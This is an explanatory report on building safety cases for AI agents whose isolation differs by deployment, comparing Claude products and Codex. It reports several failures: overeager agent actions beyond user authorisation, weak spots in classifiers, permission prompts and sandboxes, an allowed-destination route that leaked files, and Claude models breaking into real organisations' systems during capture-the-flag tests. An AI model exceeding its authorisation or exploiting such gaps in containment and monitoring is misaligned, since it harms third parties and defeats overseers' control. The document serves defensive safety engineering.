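# Writing safety cases for AI agents whose guarantees differ by deployment environment

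## Safety cases, deployment environments and isolation

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms and aircraft, and since 2024 AI developers and government institutes have been working out how to write them for AI systems. The environment is hard to specify for an AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools that let it act, because one agent can run in many deployment environments. A deployment environment is everything around the agent that affects what it can do: the machine, the operating system, the network, the credentials, the tools, the monitoring and the users.

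Whether a coding agent is contained depends on where it runs, even when the model is identical. Such an agent reads source code, edits files, runs commands and installs other people's software. A company might run it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the company destroys after each task. A developer might run it on a laptop in a light sandbox, a restricted setting that lets the agent's commands write to only one folder. Another developer might run it on a laptop with no sandbox, where it can do whatever that developer's own account can do. If the documentation for all three said "the agent is contained", that would be true or nearly true in the virtual machine, true of files and perhaps nothing else in the light sandbox, and false on the laptop with no sandbox.

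Agent deployments commonly differ in isolation and oversight. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models in agents, describes some products that give each task its own cloud sandbox, with network restrictions and a private copy of the files, and others that let the operator choose anything from full autonomy to approval of every tool call. Other safeguards may change along with the sandbox. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) compared a collection of agent frameworks and found that every one with container isolation also had a policy engine, software that checks proposed actions against rules. Only 23% of the others had one, and frameworks that run tools directly on the host more often relied on asking the user or filtering commands. This correlation across projects does not show that any particular product loses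 its other safeguards along with its container, but it is a reason to suspect that a safety argument written for a well-isolated agent relies on several safeguards that a less isolated one lacks.

### The parts of a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Interest grew considerably after explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform. According to *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2024), the public inquiry wanted a safety case that operators would update at regular intervals and whenever there was a major change of circumstances.

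A safety case is built from a list of hazards, or potential sources of harm, and an estimate of each one's risk, which combines the probability and severity of the harm. For an agent, both depend on the environment. If a coding agent deletes everything it can reach, a company running it in a disposable virtual machine has to restart the task, while a developer running it directly on a laptop may lose years of work.

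Feakins and colleagues argue that most safety cases for advanced AI come too late. Teams test a finished model, find nothing alarming and conclude that it is safe to deploy. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds at it are only one part of the safety argument. This criticism applies less to a firm that only installs someone else's agent, since the firm had no say in the training, but it applies fully to the deployment environment, which the firm designs.

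*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how claims, evidence and arguments fit together in a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test report, that establishes facts people can trust. The argument is the rule that links the evidence to the claim. Suppose the claim is that a coding agent cannot write outside its project folder, and the evidence is a log from a test machine on which the sandbox blocked every such attempt. The argument then has to justify applying the test result to a customer's laptop. This step is easy to omit because the log seems to support the claim without it.

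Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, call the omission over-claiming: reading the result of a bounded experiment as a guarantee about deployment. In their hypothetical example, software for a robot arm passes a large suite of simulated tests and then makes unsafe contact on a real robot, because the simulator idealised the gripper and the timing. They propose that testers describe any such experiment by eight things,

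S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R).

Here U stands for the software or machine being tested, E for the model of its surroundings, B for the boundary around it, C for the inputs that testers can vary, M for the monitors, I for the means of intervening, A for the preserved records and R for the remaining risk. In this definition, "AI sandbox" means the whole experiment, which is broader than the sense of "sandbox" used in this report. For a coding agent, E and B are the most likely to differ between the tester's machine and the user's. A reader who has the test results without E and B cannot tell how widely the results apply.

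Lee and colleagues describe a difficulty that older industries seldom faced. A conventional safety case assumes that the owner can freeze the approved configuration, but the owner of an AI application often depends on a model that another company may update without notice. The model can therefore change as well as its deployment environment.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way to draw safety arguments as diagrams. It began at the University of York in the early 1990s. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six main elements. The examples in the table are invented.

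| Element | What it holds | Example for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The agent cannot alter files outside the project folder |
| Strategy | An explanation of how lower goals support a higher one | Argument over each route by which the agent can write to disk |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | Report of the file-access tests, section 3 |
| Context | Information that fixes the scope or meaning of a goal or strategy | The agent runs in the company's standard virtual machine |
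| Assumption | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | The software that runs the virtual machine keeps it apart from its host |
| Justification | A reason for choosing a goal or strategy | The company's security standard recommends arguing route by route |

Two kinds of arrow join the elements. A "supported by" arrow runs down from a goal to the goals or evidence that support it. An "in the context of" arrow runs sideways to a context, an assumption or a justification. According to the standard, the diagram lets other people see what the author relies on, but drawing an argument does not make it true.

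In the standard's own running example, the top goal is that a mechanical press is acceptably safe to operate within one named plant, and separate context elements point to the press's design, its operation and the plant. Nothing in the argument covers the same press in a different plant. A coding agent can have a case of the same shape:

- G1 (goal): The agent cannot damage the user's files outside the project folder.
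- C1 (context of G1): The agent runs in a virtual machine that can reach only the project folder on the user's computer.
- G2 (supports G1): Commands that the agent runs cannot delete the user's other files.
- G3 (supports G1): Software that the agent installs cannot alter the user's other files.

Neither G2 nor G3 mentions a virtual machine, and under the standard neither has to, because context attached to a goal applies to the whole argument beneath it. Assumptions carry down in the same way, but justifications must be restated if they are needed again lower down. Leaving out repeated context keeps diagrams readable, but it also makes G3 look like an unconditional promise to anyone who reads it alone. If G3 were copied unchanged into the documentation for the bare laptop, it would be false. The standard also warns against letting a term change meaning between the top and bottom of an argument,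 so that evidence about application software ends up supporting a claim about all software. The same could easily happen with "the sandbox" if the top of a case uses it to mean a virtual machine and the tests at the bottom used something lighter.

A deeper problem with C1 is that the authoritative definitions of GSN don't settle what attaching a context means, as Graydon (2014) showed in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*. The author might be asserting that the system in operation matches the description, specifying which system the argument is about, or just pointing the reader to a document. If C1 is an assertion, it is false as soon as one customer runs the agent elsewhere, so someone should be checking for this. If it only marks the scope, a customer running the agent elsewhere doesn't make it false, and no one is responsible for checking.

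Graydon argues that the standard's rules exclude the first reading, since they forbid using context to support a claim. Yet some safety engineers evidently do treat context as having to be true. Graydon discusses a published example about an insulin pump, in which the pump's design document serves as context and a separate argument addresses the chance that patients alter the pump in use. That argument rests on the patients' sense of responsibility, the absence of reports of tampering, and checks inside the pump that would probably reveal it. For a software developer with full rights over a laptop, the internal checks carry over much better than the appeal to responsibility, which looks weak because changing settings is part of a developer's normal work.

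It is therefore sensible to use context to mark the scope and to add a separate goal, "this installation matches C1", with its own evidence. This adds one claim per installation and gives reviewers a place in the argument to check for a mismatch.

### Context, assumption, defeater and invalidating condition

People who discuss safety cases often run four ideas together, and with agents the differences matter because each calls for a different action.

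Context is the recorded description of the system, its use and its surroundings, and readers should judge a claim within that context. For example, the context might state that "the agent runs in a container on the company's build servers and can contact only the internal package store." The author has to describe the context precisely.

An assumption is something that the case takes as true without proving it, such as "The administrators install security updates on those servers promptly." This may well be true, but the case offers no evidence for it, and a reader is entitled to ask who could supply some.

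A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. An example is "The file-access tests ran on a different operating system from the one on the build servers." A defeater may turn out to be groundless, but someone still has to answer it, here by running new tests or showing that the difference is harmless.

An invalidating condition is a circumstance that removes the support for a claim, such as someone starting the agent outside its container. Someone has to detect the condition and then withdraw the claim for that installation, because argument can't resolve it.

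Much of the literature uses "defeater" for the last two together. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) defines defeaters as any factors, conditions or events that weaken or invalidate a safety claim. One example is that a small drone's battery charge is sufficient to complete the flight, unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated. An engineer can investigate this doubt before the flight, but during the flight it describes something that may be happening. The taxonomy has seven broad categories. One of them, contextual defeaters, covers assumptions that fail in the operating environment through faults, human error, wrong configuration, failed monitoring or outside conditions. The taxonomy is based on only six safety arguments, so the list is surely incomplete, but every item has an obvious counterpart for a coding agent.

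*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and lists 16 things that a record of a defeater should contain, including the operating context in which the defeater applies and the arrangements for monitoring it, with triggers for reviewing it. An author who fills in the trigger has in effect turned a doubt into an invalidating condition. The 2021 version of GSN can also record the outcome, since it lets a reviewer challenge any element, including context, and mark it as defeated. AI safety cases have begun to record defeaters. For example, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) does so in a case for a coding agent at a fictional robotics company.

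*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a published safety case that did not make clear where it applied. Six reviewers, each working about a day a week for three months, examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. DeepMind stated that the case applied to "internal deployment". The reviewers could not establish which teams that meant, what those teams would use the model for, who would oversee them, or whether the case extended to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether it covered only the bare language model or included the tools, memory and guardrails around it. They wanted a sub-argument explaining what observed behaviour would make the case invalid. Their contact with DeepMind was limited, so the missing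 descriptions may exist inside the company, but an outside reader could not tell whether the case covered a given use of the model.

### Control arguments

How much the deployment environment matters to a safety case depends on the kind of argument the case makes. *Safety Cases* (2024) distinguishes four kinds. An inability argument is that an AI system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument is that it could not do so given the control measures around it. A trustworthiness argument is that the system behaves desirably even though it could do substantial harm. A deference argument relies on the judgement of other, credible AI systems.

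Developers often cannot use the inability argument for ordinary coding agents, because these agents need dangerous abilities, such as deleting files, to program well. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that inability arguments would stop being central as capabilities grew, and judged that developers did not yet have well-established methods for supporting the other three kinds of argument.

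A control argument claims that safeguards around an AI system would prevent serious harm even if the model tried to cause it. Its main advantage is that nobody has to establish what the model would do without those safeguards. However, many of the safeguards belong to the environment, so the argument no longer holds if the model is moved without them. A trustworthiness argument rests mainly on facts about the model, which is the same file on a bare laptop as in a virtual machine, so it still gives some reason to trust a well-behaved model after a move. That reason may be weaker in the new environment. Lee and colleagues point out that an AI system's behaviour varies with its prompts and that deployment context shifts its risks, so a model that behaved well in tests may not do so with a new set of tools.

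Safeguards of this kind also matter when no one suspects the model of misbehaving. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites two accidents in which ordinary human error did enormous damage. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In July 2024, a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers point out that neither accident required skill or concealment, only access to a privileged channel and a failure of the usual checks. Access and checks are features of the deployment environment, so a safety case that describes only the model omits them. The reviewers chose two extreme cases, which don't show how often such accidents happen.

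### Kinds of isolation

Isolation means technical limits on what an agent can read, change or contact, whatever it tries to do. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends explicit limits for every component an agent runs, including a restricted view of files, bounded network access and no credentials unless someone grants them.

Permission prompts barely fit the definition. The agent stops before an action, and a person approves or refuses it. Once the person approves, the prompt no longer restricts the action, so the limit depends on how carefully the person reviews each request, including the fortieth of the afternoon.

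Process sandboxes, containers and virtual machines all isolate running code, but they differ in what enforces the isolation. The kernel, the core of an operating system, decides which files, devices and connections other programs may use. In a process sandbox, the kernel applies a list of restrictions to one program and the programs it starts. A container gives a group of programs its own view of the files, the network and the other running programs. These programs still use the host's kernel, so any claim about the container depends partly on that kernel. Singh and colleagues note that containers also depend on the configuration of the host and on the origin of the image, the package of files from which a container starts. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, separates it from the host. A claim about a virtual machine therefore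 depends on the hypervisor and on which folders the host shares with it.

None of these boundaries controls what an agent does to other systems over a network. An agent with the password to a company's customer database can empty that database even from inside a flawless virtual machine. Operators therefore generally need to limit network access and withhold credentials as well as put a boundary around the code.

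| Kind of isolation | What it limits | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | Actions without a person's consent | An attentive user who understands the request |
| Process sandbox | The files and system functions open to one program and its offspring | The host's kernel, and a list of restrictions that matches what its author intended |
| Container | The files, programs and network that a group of programs can see | A kernel shared with the host, correct host configuration, an image from a trustworthy source |
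| Virtual machine | Access to anything on the host outside the simulated computer | The hypervisor, and a careful choice of what the host shares |
| Network limits | The addresses that the agent can contact | Rules that cover every connection, and permitted services that are safe for the agent to use |
| Withheld credentials | What the agent can do in other systems under someone's name | The absence of usable passwords and keys from everything the agent can read |

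The whole table also assumes that all of the agent's tools sit inside the limits. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* observes that a sandbox no longer gives complete protection if the agent can call helper tools that run outside it.

The table makes it possible to replace "the agent is contained" with a true claim about each environment. In the virtual machine, the agent cannot change the user's other files, provided that the hypervisor works and the host shares only the project folder. In the light sandbox, the agent's commands cannot write outside the project folder, provided that the kernel enforces the restrictions and nobody has loosened them. On the bare laptop, the best available claim may be that the agent asks before it runs a command, which is about how the agent interacts with its user and hardly about containment.

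Different people are responsible for these provisos. A cloud company maintains the hypervisor, an administrator configures the host, the agent's maker writes the default restrictions and the user answers the prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that responsibility for agents is similarly divided across the industry, among developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and concludes that no single actor can ensure an agent's safety. The maker who signs the safety case can therefore check only some of the statements it depends on.

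## Three Claude products with three kinds of isolation

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, offers three products in which Claude runs code, each of which isolates the code differently. The chat service claude.ai runs it in a container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code, a coding agent, runs it on the user's own computer, behind permission prompts and an optional operating-system sandbox. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, at first ran it in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Anthropic's May 2026 engineering essay, *How we contain Claude across products*, describes all three designs and several of their failures. Willison (2026), a programmer who often complains that sandboxes are too poorly documented to trust, called the essay a "fantastic overview".

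The essay contains much of the material for a control argument, though it is not itself a safety case. Anthropic thinks better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, but that the damage a failure could do keeps growing because people give agents more access. Its own developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused a year earlier. Anthropic limits the potential damage mainly through isolation.

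### claude.ai: a container on Anthropic's servers

The container in claude.ai runs under gVisor, software that handles most of the code's requests itself instead of passing them to the host's kernel. This makes a flaw in the kernel much harder to reach. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* rates isolation as excellent for both gVisor and virtual machines if they are set up correctly, and as dependent on setup for ordinary containers. gVisor also slows programs down, and those that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower.

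The code can reach the current session's files, which disappear when the session ends, but not the user's computer. gVisor and Anthropic's server network enforce these limits, and the user doesn't have to understand or approve any command. Anthropic runs every layer, so it can check nearly everything the claim depends on. The main parties at risk are Anthropic and its other customers, whose code runs on the same infrastructure, so a safety case would need a separate claim that one customer's session cannot reach another's.

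### Claude Code: approvals and an optional sandbox

At first, Claude Code could read freely but had to ask the user before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic relied on the typical user being a developer who can read a shell command and judge its risk. Within weeks, users were paying less attention to the permission prompts.

Anthropic then added a sandbox, which uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a sandboxed command can by default read almost any file on the computer, but can write only inside the project folder and contact only approved internet domains. The operating system enforces the file limits, and a proxy outside the sandbox, which relays network traffic, enforces the list of domains. The sandbox therefore supports a claim that commands cannot damage the developer's other files, but it supports a claim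 that they cannot read private files only if someone has listed the folders containing those files as off limits.

Even the claim about damage covers less than it seems. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains that the sandbox, once the developer turns it on, applies to shell commands and the programs they start, while Claude's built-in file tools follow separate permission rules. Tool servers, which are programs that give an agent more abilities, run on the computer without a sandbox. If a computer can't run the sandbox, as is the case for any that uses Windows without a Linux layer, Claude Code by default shows a warning and continues without it, though an administrator can make it stop instead. If a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may ask the user for permission to run it outside the sandbox, unless an administrator has disabled such exceptions.

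Anthropic notes that the built-in sandbox is the only isolation Claude Code can enforce by itself. A company can give its developers a standard container, but they can still run the agent outside it unless the company's device-management software prevents this. A safety case that claims "this installation is sandboxed" therefore needs evidence from the device-management settings.

Prompts also depend on the user's instructions expressing the user's own wishes. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt, and Claude completed the task in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits in the environment would have prevented the harm, because a check that compares Claude's actions with the user's request would have found no mismatch.

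### What the percentages measure

Anthropic's essay gives three figures that readers could mistake for measures of safety. The first is that users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Most prompts were probably for harmless actions, so even a perfectly careful user would approve a large majority. The figure doesn't measure how often users approve something dangerous.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which puts the approval rate at 97%, reports a later experiment on that question. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working in an artificial project where they had nothing of their own to lose, so developers may refuse more often on real work. Their refusal rate would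 have to be several times higher before a safety case could treat approval as a strong safeguard.

The second figure is that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. It comes from internal testing and dates from the sandbox's launch in 2025, which Anthropic announced in *Beyond permission prompts*. It measures interruptions, so removing every prompt would have counted as a 100% reduction. It relates to safety only indirectly, in that people who see fewer prompts may read each one more carefully. The testers' decline over a session makes this plausible.

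The third figure, about 83%, is the share of "overeager" actions that Claude Code's auto mode caught. Auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, a model that reviews proposed actions and blocks the dangerous ones. An action is overeager when Claude tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by deleting files that seemed to be in the way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the test, which used 52 real overeager actions from employees' sessions. The classifier missed nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true catch rate could plausibly lie between about 70% and 91%.

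The 83% figure may also be too high. An employee had refused each of the 52 actions or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set contains none that everybody overlooked. Anthropic also used the set to tune part of the classifier. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Anthropic warns that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high.

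Auto mode nevertheless compares well with what most users do. In the experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode. These users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

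In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, unless a user or administrator had fixed another setting. A safety case written that spring might have assumed that a person approves each command. The change made that assumption false for many users who had done nothing themselves. It was already false for the quarter of interactive sessions that started with permission prompts bypassed.

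### Claude Cowork: moving parts out of the virtual machine

Anthropic did not expect Cowork's users to judge shell commands, so it wanted a boundary that would hold whatever they clicked. Cowork's first version ran in a virtual machine under the hypervisor that comes with macOS or Windows. The virtual machine could access only a folder the user had chosen and Claude's own settings folder. Passwords and keys stayed outside the virtual machine. Claude could still ruin the contents of the chosen folder. Users can reduce that risk by sharing the folder as read-only or without permission to delete.

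At first the agent loop, the program that sends the conversation to the model and carries out the actions it chooses, also ran inside the virtual machine. With the loop there, no component outside the virtual machine could grant Claude an exception. Claude Code does have such a component, which decides for each command whether to apply the sandbox.

This design was unreliable because Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the loop onto the user's computer and kept only code execution in the virtual machine. (Anthropic made a similar change in Managed Agents, a product for developers, so that a session could continue after a container failed.) Anthropic judged that moving the loop had minimal security impact, since the virtual machine still limits the file and network access of any code the agent runs.

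According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the loop on the user's computer starts code, reads and writes files in connected folders, and fetches web pages, and a permission system inside the application limits what the loop can reach. The table tests five claims that a safety case could have made about the first version.

| Claim about the first version | After the loop moved out |
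|---|---|
| Commands and programs that Claude runs cannot change files outside the shared folders | Still holds, and the hypervisor still enforces it |
| Claude's file tools cannot change files outside the shared folders | Holds only if the application checks every request correctly |
| The virtual machine's network filter covers Claude's web requests | False for pages that the loop fetches, which depend on the application's rules |
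| No component outside the virtual machine can grant Claude an exception | Needs new evidence, since the loop is now outside |
| Claude cannot touch the user's files when the virtual machine is down | False, because the file and web tools keep working |

Anthropic's judgement is reasonable on the first claim, which covers arbitrary code, the hardest thing to contain. The file tools perform a few fixed operations, which are easier to check. But Anthropic's own record is a reason to be cautious about the second claim. Across all three products, widely used components such as gVisor and the hypervisors held up, while software that Anthropic built around them failed. The application's permission system is also Anthropic's own software. A safety case for the first version could have relied mainly on the hypervisor, but one for the second version also needs tests of the permission system.

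Anthropic later moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine as well. They had been hard to audit there and tended to break when the virtual machine was updated, and some needed to reach programs on the user's computer, such as databases. This change affects a safety case more than the first one did, because a tool server can be almost any software and may have all of the user's access. The claim "whatever Claude does on this computer stays inside the virtual machine" now needs the exception "apart from what the installed tool servers do".

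Anthropic treats these servers like any other software a user might install, and lets administrators decide which ones to allow. This division of labour is defensible, but it turns part of Anthropic's guarantee into an application condition, a requirement that the maker passes to whoever installs or operates the product. The customer has to know about the condition and meet it.

Customers received the new design at different times. In June 2026, organisations that had joined during the research preview were still on the older architecture, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*. Cowork then began moving from users' computers to the cloud. In August, users could still choose between local and cloud sessions, according to *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*. Since 6 October, new tasks on individual plans have run on Anthropic's servers, and *Use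 Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* states that users cannot switch back. Some existing installations still have local sessions.

In a cloud session, both the loop and the code run in a temporary sandbox that Anthropic destroys afterwards. Claude can open local files only in folders the user has connected, and only while the desktop application is running. This design protects the user's computer from Claude's code better than the local design did, but it means a safety case cannot claim that the code runs on hardware the customer controls. If a safety case names "Claude Cowork" as its context without specifying the architecture, readers cannot tell which of these claims apply.

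### What an allowed destination permits

Agents usually need some network access, so operators give them a list of permitted destinations. Cowork's list had to include Anthropic's service, because the product cannot work without it. An outside report then showed that a user's files could leave through that service and end up in someone else's account. The filter had worked as designed, since it checked the destination, which was on the list.

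The false assumption was that a permitted destination is harmless whatever the agent does there. Anthropic now treats each entry on the list as permission to use every function the agent can reach at that address. The claim "the agent can contact only approved services" was true throughout the incident, but it was not enough to conclude that the user's files would stay private. That conclusion also requires a claim about what each service will do with the data it receives, and that claim can stop being true if a service adds a function.

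To remedy this, Anthropic added a second filter that allows requests to Anthropic's service only if they belong to the current session. This filter runs inside the virtual machine because software outside it cannot tell where a request came from. This placement adds the assumption that the agent cannot interfere with a filter on its own side of the boundary. Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal of Microsoft argue in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026) that controls inside an environment the agent can influence guarantee nothing. In cloud sessions, Anthropic enforces the destination list from outside the sandbox.

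### Isolation and the customer's own monitoring

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. This software treats Cowork's virtual machine as a single process and cannot inspect activity inside it. When companies' security teams asked why, Anthropic answered that the isolation that contained Claude also blocked their monitoring.

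A company that replaces a light sandbox with a virtual machine may therefore have stronger evidence that the agent's code cannot damage the rest of the computer, but weaker evidence that the company's security team would notice if the agent misused the files it is allowed to change. If the safety case relied on both claims, it needs new evidence for the second.

Anthropic offers event logs as a partial replacement. Administrators read them after the fact, which Anthropic acknowledges is not the same as live monitoring. In June 2026 Cowork's activity did not appear in the company's audit logs, though administrators could collect it by another route. By October Anthropic had added it to the interface that customers use for compliance checks. Anthropic's own software produces these records, so a customer who relies on them is assuming they are complete and cannot easily verify this from outside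 the virtual machine. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* surveyed 70 agent projects and found that moderate isolation was common but rigorous auditing was rare.

### OpenAI's Codex on macOS, Linux and Windows

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has much the same default policy on every operating system. It can read files almost anywhere, write inside the project folder, and use the network only with the user's approval. These limits apply to the commands Codex runs and any programs those commands start. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the mechanism that enforces the policy depends on the operating system.

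On macOS, Codex uses Seatbelt, which is built into the system. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap to restrict what a command can reach and seccomp, a kernel feature, to restrict the requests a program may make. The Linux sandbox depends more on the particular machine. OpenAI's *Sandbox* advises users to install bubblewrap because the substitute that comes with Codex needs a kernel feature that some Linux systems restrict. Inside a container, the sandbox may not work at all. In that case, OpenAI advises users to configure the container to provide the isolation and switch off Codex's own, so the claim then depends on whoever configured the container.

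Windows had no ready-made equivalent that suited a coding agent. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, recalls that in September 2025 Windows users had to approve nearly every command or let Codex run without restrictions. OpenAI's first Windows sandbox used the system's own access checks to limit where commands could write. Its network limit was only "advisory" because it depended on programs obeying certain settings, and Wiesen considered it too weak to withstand hostile code. The current design runs commands under separate Windows accounts and uses the Windows firewall to block their traffic, but an administrator has to approve the installation.

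OpenAI's *Windows* explains that Codex falls back to the weaker sandbox when it cannot complete the stronger setup, for example because company policy forbids new accounts or firewall changes. The weaker sandbox may therefore be especially common on company-managed laptops, whose owners often have the most to protect. Windows users can also get the Linux sandbox by running Codex in WSL2, a Linux environment within Windows.

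A working Windows sandbox can also stop working. OpenAI lists moving a project, changing the machine's permissions and changing Windows policies as possible causes. None of these is a change to Codex, so reviewing the safety case only when Codex is updated would miss them all.

### The strongest claim for each environment

Each claim in the table assumes default settings unless the row says otherwise, and each invalidating condition is one example among several.

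| Environment | Strongest supportable claim | Main assumption | One invalidating condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai code execution | Claude's code can reach neither the user's computer nor another customer's session | Anthropic has configured gVisor and its server network correctly | Someone finds a serious flaw in gVisor and Anthropic has not yet fixed it |
| Claude Code without a sandbox | A person or a classifier reviews most risky actions before they happen | The reviewer recognises danger and judges consent correctly | The developer starts a session with prompts bypassed |
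| Claude Code with its built-in sandbox | Shell commands cannot write outside the project folder | The operating system enforces the limits and nobody has widened them | The sandbox cannot start, and Claude Code continues after a warning |
| Cowork, first version | Nothing that Claude does can change local files outside the shared folders | The hypervisor works and the user has shared only suitable folders | Anthropic moves the customer to the newer architecture |
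| Cowork, local session with the loop outside | Code run in the virtual machine cannot change files outside the connected folders | The hypervisor works and the folder settings are correct | A fault in the hypervisor exposes other files |
| Cowork, cloud session | Claude's file tools can reach local files only in connected folders, while the desktop application is open | The application checks every request correctly | A faulty update to the application lets requests through unchecked |
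| Codex on macOS | Commands cannot write outside the workspace or use the network without approval | Seatbelt enforces the policy that Codex gives it | The user selects full access |
| Codex on Linux or WSL2 | The same as on macOS | The machine supports bubblewrap and seccomp | Codex runs in a container that blocks its sandbox |
| Codex on Windows, stronger sandbox | The same as on macOS | The separate accounts and firewall rules are in place | A policy change makes Codex fall back to the weaker sandbox |
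| Codex on Windows, fallback sandbox | Commands cannot write to protected folders outside the workspace | Windows permissions on those folders are strict enough | Someone gives every account permission to write to one of those folders |

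## Two assumptions about Anthropic's own environments that proved false

In 2026, Anthropic found that two assumptions it had been relying on about environments it ran or commissioned had been false for months, even though it knows its models' environments better than any customer does. It had believed that some machines it used to test its models were offline, and that its filters against biological weapons covered everyone it had not vetted.

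### Test machines that were supposed to be offline

Before Anthropic releases a model, it measures how well the model can attack computer systems. One test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, supplied the environment for some of these exercises. On 30 July 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude reached the internet from that environment and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

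Anthropic and Irregular had both assumed that the machines had no internet connection, and Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between the two companies, had left the connection open. The models did not have to break out of their environment to reach the internet, and Axios corrected its story on this point in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*.

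Anthropic's account leaves open which company should have checked the connection, but it suggests why neither did. An exercise with only fictional targets looks harmless. Anthropic had also begun a company-wide effort in April to strengthen its security, but it admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

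Anthropic discovered the error because of an accident at OpenAI, which disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, stopped them all that day, and had identified the three incidents by 24 July. It initially managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

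Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found the three incidents in six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. That rate, about one run in 23,500, counts only runs in which a model found the open connection and then broke into a real system. It is not the failure rate of the isolation, because it excludes any run in which the machine was connected but the model solved the exercise as intended.

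In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic what the 141,006 runs covered and whether it could affirm that there had been no other incidents. There had been one other, in January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had missed it because the AI agents it used to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a set from machines that also had internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The January incident meant that the assumption had been false for about six months before anyone tested it.

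Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's fuller assessment (corrected on 10 September), a first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents, seven runs in all, and no others as severe. Another serious case in those records seems unlikely, provided that the first scan detected those signs and Claude judged the flagged transcripts well.

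### Why isolation carried the whole argument

In Anthropic's products, classifiers block attempts to use Claude for cyberattacks. Leaving them on during a capture-the-flag exercise would mean measuring the classifiers as well as the model, so Anthropic runs these exercises without them and without its usual monitoring for misuse. It acknowledges that this is safe only if the environment keeps the model contained. Apart from the models' safety training, Anthropic had been relying largely on what it calls "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment.

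The isolation did hold in part, because the exercises ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or customer data. The claim "the test environment is isolated" would have been true of Anthropic's own data but not of everyone else's.

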